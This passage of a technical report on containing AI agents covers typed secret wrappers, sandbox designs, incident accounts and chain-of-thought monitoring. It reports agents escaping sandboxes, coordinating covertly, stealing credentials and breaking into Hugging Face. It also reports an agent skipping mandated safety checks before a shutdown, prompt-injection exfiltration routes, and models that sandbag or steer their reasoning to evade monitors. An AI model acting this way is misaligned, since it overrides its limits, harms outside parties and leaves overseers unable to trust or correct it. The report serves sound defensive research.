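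  key.map(k => k.length)
}
```

The first line obtains a token for the secrets folder, which is valid only until the closing brace. The second reads the file and gets its text in a wrapper. The function in the third line uses no token, so its type is `String -> Int` and the compiler accepts the program. The result is a wrapped number. If the agent prints it, the agent sees only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the number on a separate channel.

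In the benchmark runs, an agent tried to print a GitHub key from inside the wrapper. In the program above, that would change the third line to:

```scala
  key.map(k => println(k))
```

Printing needs a token for output. If that token is named `io`, the function has the type `String ->{io} Unit`, where `Unit` means that it returns no useful value. The `map` method requires a function of type `String -> Unit`, with no tokens. The compiler reports the mismatch and the program never runs, so it never opens the file.

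The compiler rejects every function that could print, without checking whether a particular line leaks a secret, so it would also reject a function that printed "done" and ignored the key.

The same method limits how long a permission lasts. If the program tried to return a function that could read the secrets folder later, the compiler would reject the program, because the function's type would have to name the folder's token, which doesn't exist outside the braces.

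An agent's task often depends on what a secret text says as well as on its length. The agent can pass the wrapped text to a second model that the user trusts, perhaps one on the user's own computer, and get back a wrapped answer. It can then save a summary of a confidential contract without reading the contract or the summary. FIDES hides data from its planner in a similar way but checks its information-flow labels while the agent runs. TACIT also makes some checks at run time, such as whether a file path lies inside the permitted folder.

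### Security and task success in the experiments

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext, such as an emergency replacement of passwords. They ran each model through all 131 trials with and without the wrapper. The table gives the number of trials in which secret text appeared in the agent's output.

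| Trials | Claude Sonnet 4.6, no wrapper | MiniMax M2.5, no wrapper | Either model, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 tasks with injections | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 11 malicious requests | 2 | 8 | 0 |

These trials measure exactly the property the types guarantee, so the zeros mainly show that the implementation has no obvious holes. Sonnet resisted every injection without the wrapper, and the wrapper made a difference only when the user was the attacker. The wrapper did not make either agent less useful. On the 120 tasks, Sonnet succeeded in 99 percent of trials with it and 83 percent without it, and MiniMax succeeded in 90 percent with it and 88 percent without it. Sonnet's improvement may be an artifact, because without the wrapper Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

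On AgentDojo, TACIT let one attack through in more than 1,900 trials with two other models. In that trial, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review in which the attacker recommended a different one. Odersky and colleagues say TACIT completed tasks at a rate comparable to that of CaMeL, a design that tracks labels on data at run time. But individual results vary widely. With o4-mini, TACIT completed 53 percent of the office tasks and CaMeL 81 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64 percent of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1 percent.

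Odersky and colleagues also compared typed programs with ordinary tool calls on two benchmarks that don't include attacks. In τ²-bench (tau2-bench), the agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 real software problems from GitHub. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary tool calls | Typed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
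| τ²-bench, airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8 | 45.2 |
| τ²-bench, airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| τ²-bench, airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| τ²-bench, retail | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| τ²-bench, retail | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1 | 77.5 |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3 | 41.7 |

The typed agents did slightly better in all six customer-service comparisons. Odersky and colleagues attribute this to clearer interfaces and feedback from the compiler. An ordinary flight-search tool returns raw JSON, while the typed version specifies in advance that it returns a list of flights, each with a price, a date and other named fields. If the agent misuses a field, the compiler reports the error before the program can change a booking.

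Depending on the model and setting, between 0.3 and 7.9 percent of the programs needed rewriting, usually only once. One common mistake was writing an amount such as $50 inside text, where Scala gives the dollar sign a special meaning. Compiling took less than a second, so most of the delay from a mistake came from the model writing a new version.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of types, because the typed agents could also combine several calls in one program. The customer-service tools also returned ordinary data without the wrapper, so the scores measure how writing Scala affects performance but not how protecting secrets affects it.

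On SWE-bench Lite, the typed agent solved 125 problems and the ordinary one 130, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Odersky and colleagues suggest that coding depends heavily on the shell, which agents use less naturally through typed functions. Types also provide less assurance here, because the compiler treats a shell command as plain text, whether it lists files or deletes them.

Developers must also build the typed interface. TACIT's reusable part is about 1,000 lines of Scala and requires expertise in the experimental feature. The airline and retail interfaces are each a few hundred lines, about as long as the JSON schemas they replaced.

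### What the compiler cannot check

Odersky and colleagues acknowledge three main limits. One is that a safe program can still produce a wrong result, so the false summary of Project X would pass here too. Another is that a program's timing can leak secrets. A function inside the wrapper could run for a long time if the key begins with A and finish quickly otherwise, so anyone who measured the delay would learn one bit of information about the key.

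The third limit is the most serious for coding agents. When the agent's program starts an external command, the compiler can't check what that command does. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific commands, such as `git diff` or the build tool `sbt`, and adding a sandbox. But `sbt` runs code from the project it builds, so an agent that is allowed to edit the project and then run `sbt` can execute almost anything.

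The guarantee also depends on the compiler, TACIT's library and the trusted second model. The core of the type system has machine-checked proofs, but the restricted version of Scala that agents must use does not yet have a full proof. Sterling, whose adjudicator also relies on types, recommends adding a monitor that looks for the behavior the types should prevent, because real software has bugs.

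### Tools that change after the agent writes the call

A call that was correct when the agent wrote it can have a different effect by the time it runs. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, demonstrated this with the software that lets agents use GitHub. An agent can create a repository, a storage place for code, by giving only its name. Version 1.4 of the software makes the repository private by default, but version 1.3 makes it public. Suppose the agent writes the call for version 1.4, but the call reaches a server running version 1.3. The call is valid in both versions and doesn't record which one the agent wrote it for, so the server requests a public repository.

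This can happen when an operator updates the server or restores an older version while a call waits for the user's approval. Kim and Kang reproduced the problem by changing a test tool's default recipient during the wait. All 12 waiting calls went to the new recipient.

The GitHub repository stayed private in both versions when the call stated `private: true`, so developers could prevent this case by making every field that affects security mandatory. Mandatory fields don't help when a tool's code changes but its interface stays the same. One version of DBHub, a database tool, let a call change data in read-only mode, while a later version with the same relevant interface rejected the identical call. A compiler wouldn't detect this difference because it checks a program against the tool's declared interface, not the code that handles the call.

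Kim and Kang's remedy ties each call to the tool version the agent wrote it for. The call may run on a newer version only if the software approved that version for that call when the agent wrote it, and only after the old version has retired. The software decides whether to approve by analyzing the newer version's source code to determine what the call would do with its actual arguments.

In a test with six waiting calls, the new version would have made three repositories public. The method completed the three safe calls and blocked the others. Requiring the original version stopped all six calls, while approving the new version for every call let all six through. The analysis handled 29 of 32 official releases of four tools without adjustment and referred the other three to a person. It relies on people to write and review a profile of each tool's possible effects, and an effect missing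 from the profile could still get through.

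## Confining the agent in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials an agent can reach. The agent may run any command inside it, so nobody has to judge each one. This is useful because neither a compiler nor a gate can determine in general what a shell command will do.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) makes the case for sandboxing agents. The risk of using an agent depends on how likely something is to go wrong and how much damage could follow. Better training and filters have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows with every permission the agent receives. People could supervise each action, but they review requests less carefully as they tire of them, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts. A sandbox sets the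 same limit on the damage whether the cause is a careless user, a mistake by the model or an attacker's email.

Without a sandbox, a checker had to account for every program the email agent with a shell might write to be sure that it leaked nothing. In a sandbox, the operating system checks each attempt to open a file or a connection, so the checker only has to find out what the sandbox lets through. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) recommends testing this automatically before any agent runs, for instance by confirming that outside connections fail and that the limits on files hold.

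Agents usually have far more access than they use. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) measured this on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications. The study recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. The computer offered more than 400 kinds of system call and over 100,000 files. Both an agent and a human doing the same tasks used roughly a quarter of the system calls and a tiny fraction of the files.

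Developers could therefore have removed most of the access without affecting these tasks. But Huang and colleagues recorded what each task used while it ran, and a developer has to set the limits before a task starts, without knowing which few files it will need.

### Files, network and credentials

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox in Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on the user's computer. File isolation lets the agent change files only in its working folder. Network isolation sends all the agent's traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, which connects only to approved domains and prompts the user to approve new ones. The operating system enforces both limits, so they also apply to every script and program the agent starts.

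A sandbox needs to limit both network access and file access. With an open network, the agent can send out any secret it can read, such as an SSH key. If it can change any file, it can get around the network limit, perhaps by editing a script that the computer later runs outside the sandbox.

Credentials need separate protection, because an agent inside both limits still has to log in to the services it uses. Suppose a coding agent may contact GitHub and holds the user's GitHub credentials. An injected instruction could make it alter any project the user can alter, and all the traffic would go to an approved domain. The web version of Claude Code therefore keeps the real credentials outside the sandbox. The agent's software holds a limited credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks each request, for example by confirming that the agent is sending code to the branch the user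 chose, and then adds the real credential.

This protection depends on the other two limits. An agent that could read the whole disk might find the credentials there, and one with unrestricted network access could send out the user's code without logging in to anything.

### Three designs for different users

Anthropic uses a different boundary in each of its three main agent products. The chat service claude.ai runs Claude's code in a container on Anthropic's servers, and each container lasts for one session. A container is a group of programs that can reach only some of the machine's files and other resources. Containers normally share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program out. Anthropic adds gVisor, a program that handles the container's system calls itself, so most of them never reach the real kernel. An agent that misbehaves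 in this container can do little harm, but the agent can't work on the user's own files.

Claude Code runs on the user's computer because it needs the files there. When Anthropic first released it, users had to approve every file change, command and connection. Anthropic then added a sandbox that uses features of the operating system. Claude can now read files and change those in its workspace without asking, while network access is blocked by default. Permission prompts fell by 84 percent. That figure doesn't measure security, although users who see fewer prompts may read each one more carefully. A process outside the sandbox still decides whether the limits apply to each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can make it run a command without them.

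Claude Cowork is for office work, and Anthropic doesn't expect its users to understand shell commands. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, files and programs. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, separates the virtual machine from the user's real computer. The agent's code can reach only the folders the user shares, and Cowork can make a folder read-only or prevent deletions. Credentials stay on the real computer.

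| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Container on Anthropic's servers | Limits set by the user's operating system | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| What has to be trustworthy | gVisor and Anthropic's servers and network software | The operating system, the process that can lift the limits, and the user's approvals | The hypervisor, the network proxy and the software that shares folders |
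| What the user must understand | Nothing about the code | Shell commands | Which folders and outside services to connect |
| What a misled agent can damage | The session's container | The workspace | The shared folders |
| Delay | Starting a container | Very little | Starting a whole virtual machine |

Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine, including the loop that calls the model, and nothing outside could authorize an exception. But Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop outside and left only code execution inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code.

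Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools, out of the sandbox. Some of these servers need a database or other software on the user's computer. The servers now run like any other program the user installs, so each one that an administrator approves adds to the software people must trust.

### Data that left by permitted routes

Anthropic reports that the standard components of these designs, such as gVisor and the hypervisors, have been dependable. The failures came from components Anthropic had built itself and from routes it had left open on purpose.

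One group of flaws in Claude Code took effect before the user had agreed to anything. When a developer opened a downloaded project, Claude Code read the project's settings before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. If an attacker had put a command in those settings, Claude Code would run it. Claude Code now waits for the developer's answer before reading the settings.

In February 2026, during a security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a phishing email that asked them to run an included prompt in Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. All 25 used the same prompt, so the figure measures how reliably that prompt worked, not how often phishing succeeds.

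Current models resist most instructions hidden in documents, but this instruction came from the user, so there was no reason for the model or a filter to flag it. FIDES might also have allowed the transfer, because its policies let data leave when the decision to send it rests on trusted input, and a user's request counts as trusted. A sandbox could have stopped the theft by keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach or by blocking the outside address.

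The network limit can also work as designed and still let data out. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to use the model, so its proxy let through all traffic to Anthropic's domain. An outside report to Anthropic showed how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker gets a file containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account into the user's shared folder. Claude follows the instructions, reads the user's other files and uploads them with the attacker's key. The proxy allows the upload to the attacker's account because it checks only that the destination is an approved domain.

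Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes a request only if it carries the token issued for that session, so requests with the attacker's key are rejected. The check couldn't be on Anthropic's servers because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer. But an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy inside it.

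Approving a domain means approving everything anyone can do through it. Schneider warned about hidden ways to send messages, so whoever writes the rules must search every approved service for them. CoSAI advises treating each permitted connection, including the one to the language model, as a way for data to leave.

Isolation can also hide an agent from the people responsible for security. Many companies install software that monitors employees' computers for suspicious activity. It can't detect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine, which it registers as a single program. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterward but acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring. The virtual machine puts a firmer limit on the damage an agent can do, but a company that relies on monitoring software may take longer to notice an agent misbehaving within that limit.

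### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. After a year of running it, Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal described four incidents in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (2026). None of them involved an attacker:

- When its GitHub login expired during a test, the agent read its own source code, reconstructed the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete it and saved the new credentials.
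- The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the test image to a free service on the public internet.
- It came across a credential in a customer's code, repeated it in its report and stored it in memory, along with a reminder not to use it.
- Its instructions required five safety checks before it shut down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because it remembered a similar case in which that had been safe.

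In the original design, the agent's code ran on the same machine as the software that enforced its rules and fetched its credentials, so the agent could inspect and interfere with that software. Microsoft moved the agent's tools and the code it writes into a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly, and kept the rest outside. The microVM blocks all outgoing connections except those Microsoft has permitted, so the screenshot upload would now fail.

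The tools still have to log in to other services, so they receive a placeholder that a proxy outside the microVM exchanges for a real, short-lived credential. Each placeholder works for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. A placeholder for one GitHub project, for example, doesn't work for any other. Placeholders alone would not have stopped the leak from Cowork, because that attacker supplied a working key. The proxy would also have to refuse credentials from any other source, as Anthropic's now does.

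Isolation doesn't address the other two incidents. The customer's credential reached the agent as part of a legitimate task. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them, but it can remove only secrets it recognizes. The shutdown was a permitted operation on a machine the agent had authority over. For now, the agent may read without asking, a person must approve every change, and the system blocks deletions. Microsoft is developing a separate check that scores each change by the operation, its target and the evidence for it, so that low-risk changes could go ahead without approval.

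CoSAI describes another case that no sandbox would have stopped. An agent booking a gym class for its user canceled a stranger's reservation, which the booking system allowed because it didn't check who was canceling. The agent used only the access its user had given it, so preventing this would have taken a rule about whose reservations it could cancel.

Microsoft also continues to find gaps in its boundary. It recently closed one that let the agent carry out a blocked action through a different channel. Another let a tool server expand what its tools could do after Microsoft had approved the server, much like the silent changes that Kim and Kang studied.

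### The Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI repeatedly escaped their sandboxes and eventually broke into another company's systems. OpenAI described the events in a technical report that August. Many of the agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in separate containers meant to keep them off the internet, but they could get the software packages they needed from Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran inside its research network.

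Artifactory was the weak point. It could fetch material from the internet, so agents that found flaws in it could use it to reach outside addresses. The agents could also store files in it with credentials they all shared. They began leaving messages there for one another, and later used these messages to exchange methods and stolen credentials.

Some of the agents' tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on this message board were among those 198. The agents inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers.

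| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Posted the first message | No response |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team observed the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights in Artifactory | After an alert, responders found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
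| July 4–7 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service, removed the shared credentials and resumed evaluations |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | No response |
| July 11–13 | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | No response |
| July 19–20 | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI computing cluster | After an alert, OpenAI stopped the evaluation and connected its agents to the break-in |

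Almost eight weeks passed between the first internet access and the alert that ended the activity. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

Staff saw the activity in late May and again on June 27, but nobody stopped it. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these early signals could have led to an earlier response. When responders rebuilt Artifactory in July, the incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

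On July 20, OpenAI required microVMs for all work in this research environment and initially blocked every outgoing connection. It also cut off access to Artifactory, which it later removed completely. It is now adding a separate network limit around each cluster, so that a compromised sandbox or service can't open a route on its own. The riskiest agents may no longer reach the internet, directly or through another service, except through a restricted service that supplies cached pages for specific tasks. Responders to a warning can now end an experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause it if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

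### Whether a better boundary would have held

Many security engineers blame the incident on how the sandbox was built. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) argues that OpenAI had not built its sandbox for hostile code, since every agent could reach one shared component with network access. Browser makers have long assumed that attackers will eventually break a sandbox, so they add further layers to limit the damage. In the forum post *deepy's shortform*, deepy proposes the simple remedy of using a local copy of the necessary packages instead of a service connected to the internet. An agent would then have to escape through software such as gVisor and a hypervisor, which is much harder than finding a flaw in a proxy.

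OpenAI first understood the incident mainly as a security problem. In September, however, OpenAI's report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributed the break-in to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. OpenAI's later review of the agents' reasoning found that such behavior had increased during training. The two explanations are compatible, since training helps explain why the agents looked for a way out, which they found through Artifactory.

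The events of July 9 support the engineers. An agent took full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It got out only by exploiting Artifactory. Without that service, the agent would have had to defeat the network controls as well. Giving agents a read-only local copy of the packages would have removed both this route and the message board. The July 19 attack on OpenAI's cluster began with a published flaw in the Linux kernel, so prompt updates might have prevented it.

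The remaining question is how well the rest of the boundary would hold against the same kind of agent. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test by a security company that August. A researcher told GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to break out of an ordinary virtual machine and read a file on the host, the computer that ran it. The company counts three escapes:

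1. The agent attacked a recently published flaw in the host's kernel. The host crashed before the agent could read the file, so this was at most a partial escape.
2. The researcher installed every available update for the host, which ran an older version of Linux. The agent got out using flaws that programmers had already fixed, because the fixes had not reached that version.
3. The researcher rebuilt the virtual machine software from the newest source code and left out unnecessary features. After about 12 hours, the agent got out by combining four flaws, three of which were new.

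The security writer Bruce Schneier discussed the test in September in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026). He wrote that containment by this method "won't work." Some of his readers replied that virtual machines were never designed as sandboxes and that experimenters were using the wrong tools.

The test favored the agent in several ways. It ran on the host with remote access to the virtual machine, so it could keep working if the virtual machine crashed, and the researcher restarted the host when the host froze. The agent was also explicitly told to escape. Ordinary coding agents have no such instructions, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't have them either.

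Other results from the test support the case for a smaller boundary. The agent found a flaw in the code that draws the virtual machine's display but couldn't use it, because the researcher had turned the display off. It also found a way to attack the host's printing service, but a separate Linux security feature protected the files it needed. When Trail of Bits repeated the test with Firecracker, a hypervisor with far fewer features, the agent crashed the host but did not escape. That was one attempt by one model, and the researcher thinks the model might have succeeded with more time.

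Installing updates promptly would therefore probably have prevented the first two attacks, and a smaller hypervisor might have prevented the third. Tighter boundaries would also have stopped the phishing theft, the leak from Cowork and the screenshot upload, but not the shutdown at Microsoft or the canceled gym reservation, where the agents misused access they were supposed to have.

### Agents that never leave their sandboxes

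In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Johns Hopkins University cryptographer Matthew Green agrees with much of the engineers' criticism. He thinks the AI companies have contained their agents so poorly that nobody can yet tell whether good containment would work. OpenAI's problems continued after its repairs. In September, it paused further training of its latest internal model because an agent had used domain name lookups to reach an outside chatbot.

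But Green doubts that a more secure sandbox would be enough, because useful agents need information from outside. He compares a sandbox to a prison with impregnable walls and a front gate that stays open all day for visitors and packages. The walls force all traffic through the gate, but someone still has to inspect it. Agents produce far too much traffic for people to read, so the inspector would have to be another model. That model would probably be cheaper and less capable, and developers who can't build models they trust couldn't trust it either.

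This argument is strongest for agents that use the open web or exchange ordinary text. Where the traffic has a fixed structure, software can check it without a model. Anthropic's proxy checks session tokens this way, and Microsoft's checks destinations and operations. Even these rules need maintenance. Green quotes an engineer on OpenAI's agent security team who describes thousands of researchers continually changing training environments, where any change may invalidate the assumptions behind a sandbox. Checking a boundary can become a lot of work if developers have to repeat it after every change, even if a single check is easy.

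Green worries most about agents that obey the wrong person without ever leaving their sandboxes. At OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes changed what other agents did by leaving instructions in a shared service. One agent had decided that attacking Hugging Face was "clearly unethical", but changed course when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Personal assistants are similarly connected through shared email, chat and documents. Green expects an attacker to eventually write a message that takes over one assistant and makes it forward the message to others. OpenAI has shown that models will pass on such messages, though Green knew of no case outside a test.

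Removing the shared service is reasonable for agents taking separate tests, but people use email assistants to exchange messages. In the Project X task, the attacker's email could make the summary include instructions for the manager's own assistant. The summary would go to the correct address, and neither assistant would have to break out of its sandbox. Information-flow labels offer more protection here than a stronger sandbox, if the manager's assistant labels the summary as untrusted.

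## Keeping the agent's reasoning readable

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but it doesn't show why the agent uses the access it has. The reason may appear in the agent's chain of thought, which is the text a reasoning model writes while working on a problem, before it acts or answers. A monitor, usually a second language model, can read this text and flag a suspicious plan before the agent carries it out.

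In the Project X task, a false summary addressed to the right manager passes every check described so far. A monitor can catch the problem if the agent's reasoning mentions that an email told it to say the project is two weeks ahead of schedule. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues report in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that misbehaving models often write such things openly, such as "Let's sabotage" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to."

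A monitor that can't see an agent's reasoning has to infer intent from its actions. This is often enough for highly destructive actions, according to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Inferring intent is much harder with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly, because a failed experiment looks the same whether the agent made an honest mistake or failed on purpose. A reviewer might have to repeat the work to find out which happened, while one sentence of the agent's reasoning could settle the question.

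Reading the reasoning still takes computing power, and OpenAI describes the amount needed to monitor all of Astra's work with tools as significant. But Davies and Bearman (2026) point out in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI believes its monitor would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face if it had been running.

### Why hard tasks put reasoning into text

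Korbak and colleagues base their case on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and as it produces each new piece of text, information moves only up the stack. A result from a high layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes it as text, which then enters at the bottom like any other input.

A model with L layers can take about L steps in a row before it has to write something down. If it writes n pieces of text, the limit rises to about n × L. On a task that needs more than about L steps in a row, the text becomes the model's working memory. People can usually read this text because the model learned language from human writing.

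On easier tasks, a model may reason in text without needing to. A monitor reading that text can still catch misbehavior, but harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence of safety because the model could have planned without writing anything. Even on hard tasks, the text may leave out the incriminating part of a plan. Some serious harms may also need little reasoning, since an agent with the right permissions can delete a database with one command.

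Even when an agent has to write out its reasoning, a monitor may not understand it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning affects reasoning text, found that monitorability was consistently lower on harder tasks. Monitorability is how well a reader of an agent's reasoning and actions can detect or predict a given behavior.

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile because it depends on how developers currently build and train models. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn higher rewards, and for reasoning models the reward usually depends only on the final result. This puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look harmless, so it can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. A different reward or architecture could remove the opportunity.

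### Design choices that preserve readability

Developers can keep the agent's reasoning in ordinary language, avoid rewarding or penalizing its content, save the raw text for reviewers, and avoid architectures that reason outside text.

Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't require its reasoning to be readable, so it can drift into a shorthand of its own. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI added plain-language translations to the reasoning it quoted in a recent report on misbehaving agents. They recommend tracking the drift by having a language model rate how easily a person could follow the text, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy), after calibrating its ratings against human ones. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) adds a rating for coverage (how much of the reasoning behind the answer appears in the text). If the ratings fall during training, the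 developer can return to an earlier version of the model.

Developers leave the content of the reasoning out of the reward because, as *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found, strong training against a monitor can teach a model to keep misbehaving but hide it. Developers can easily break this rule by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but kept its policy against grading reasoning, because it expects that enough of this grading would make models harder to monitor.

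The rule excludes process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps and might make models safer. Korbak and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, both accept that process supervision could be worth some loss of readability.

Reviewers need the full text of an agent's reasoning because a summary may omit the sentence that matters. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI gave customers only summaries. Anthropic could return the full text, but its Fable and Mythos models omitted it by default. Developers have reasons to withhold it, since competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Korbak and colleagues add that publishing it could create pressure to make it look respectable.

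Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, access to models' reasoning. Lack of access has already limited one evaluation. When Apollo Research measured how often Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, it had to compare the rate with GPT-5.5's because it had no access to the reasoning of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's architecture determines how much it can do between written words. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of writing a word and reading it. This could make the model faster and more capable, since a word carries much less information than the numbers behind it. But a monitor would have nothing to read. No leading developer has confirmed using this design.

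Looped models are an intermediate case. They still write their reasoning, but they run the same layers several times for each token. With L layers and T loops, the number of steps between tokens rises from L to L × T. Ouro-2.6B, a small looped model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, which gives 192 steps.

### Whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Readable text can still be a false account of how the model reached its answer. Davies and Bearman distinguish three kinds of unfaithful reasoning, each of which needs its own test:

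| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification | Add a hint that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing, but the words don't reflect that computation | Alter the reasoning, and check whether performance drops as expected |
| The model hides information in its choice or order of words | Paraphrase the reasoning, and check whether performance drops |

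In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked models questions with and without a hint pointing to an answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Often it didn't, and the model gave other reasons for choosing that answer. If an attacker's email can influence an agent in the same way, a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may find nothing wrong.

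Korbak and colleagues reply that reasoning text can be useful even if it is incomplete. A monitor only has to detect particular kinds of misbehavior, and one incriminating sentence can be enough. They also note that faithfulness tests typically use simple questions and don't separate what a model has to write from what it merely tends to write. A model can adopt a hinted answer without long reasoning, but planning complicated sabotage that way would be harder. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore proposes that developers show that a model could not cause a catastrophe without its written reasoning.

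Some evidence suggests that a model's reasoning can stay monitorable even when it becomes less faithful. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined models trained to reason more briefly. Their reasoning became less useful for predicting their answers to related questions, which is how the study measured faithfulness. But they acknowledged biasing hints about as often as before. Where monitorability did fall, it fell further the more the training had shortened the reasoning.

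The reply is persuasive for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. It is less persuasive for easy tasks, and innocent-looking reasoning can make problems harder to detect. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

### Measuring monitorability and paying for it

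OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) measures how well a monitor can answer a specific question about what an agent did. It uses three kinds of test:

- **Intervention.** The researchers change something in the agent's environment, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- **Process.** The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a math problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took.
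- **Outcome property.** The monitor has to predict something that the researchers can measure independently, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task.

The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of positive cases the monitor detects) × (share of negative cases it clears).

A monitor that flags every case detects all the positive ones but clears none of the negative ones, so it scores 0. One that detects 90 percent of the positive cases and clears 80 percent of the negative ones scores 0.72.

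In these tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability on a task while leaving more for a monitor to read, but it needs more computation overall. This extra computation is called the monitorability tax, a term *CoT Monitoring* had used for what developers give up by not training directly on the reasoning.

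*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* explains that a smaller model has to put more of its reasoning into words because it can do less computation for each piece of text. Using a smaller model to get more written reasoning works only for tasks that the model can complete, which may exclude the hardest work people want agents to do.

Outside researchers can run many of the same tests because Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test sets and the code for computing the score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (April 2026).

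### The decline in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. Six months later, Astra could control its chain of thought much more often. OpenAI measured this by giving models questions along with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to avoid certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (the units of text a model writes), Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, when told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

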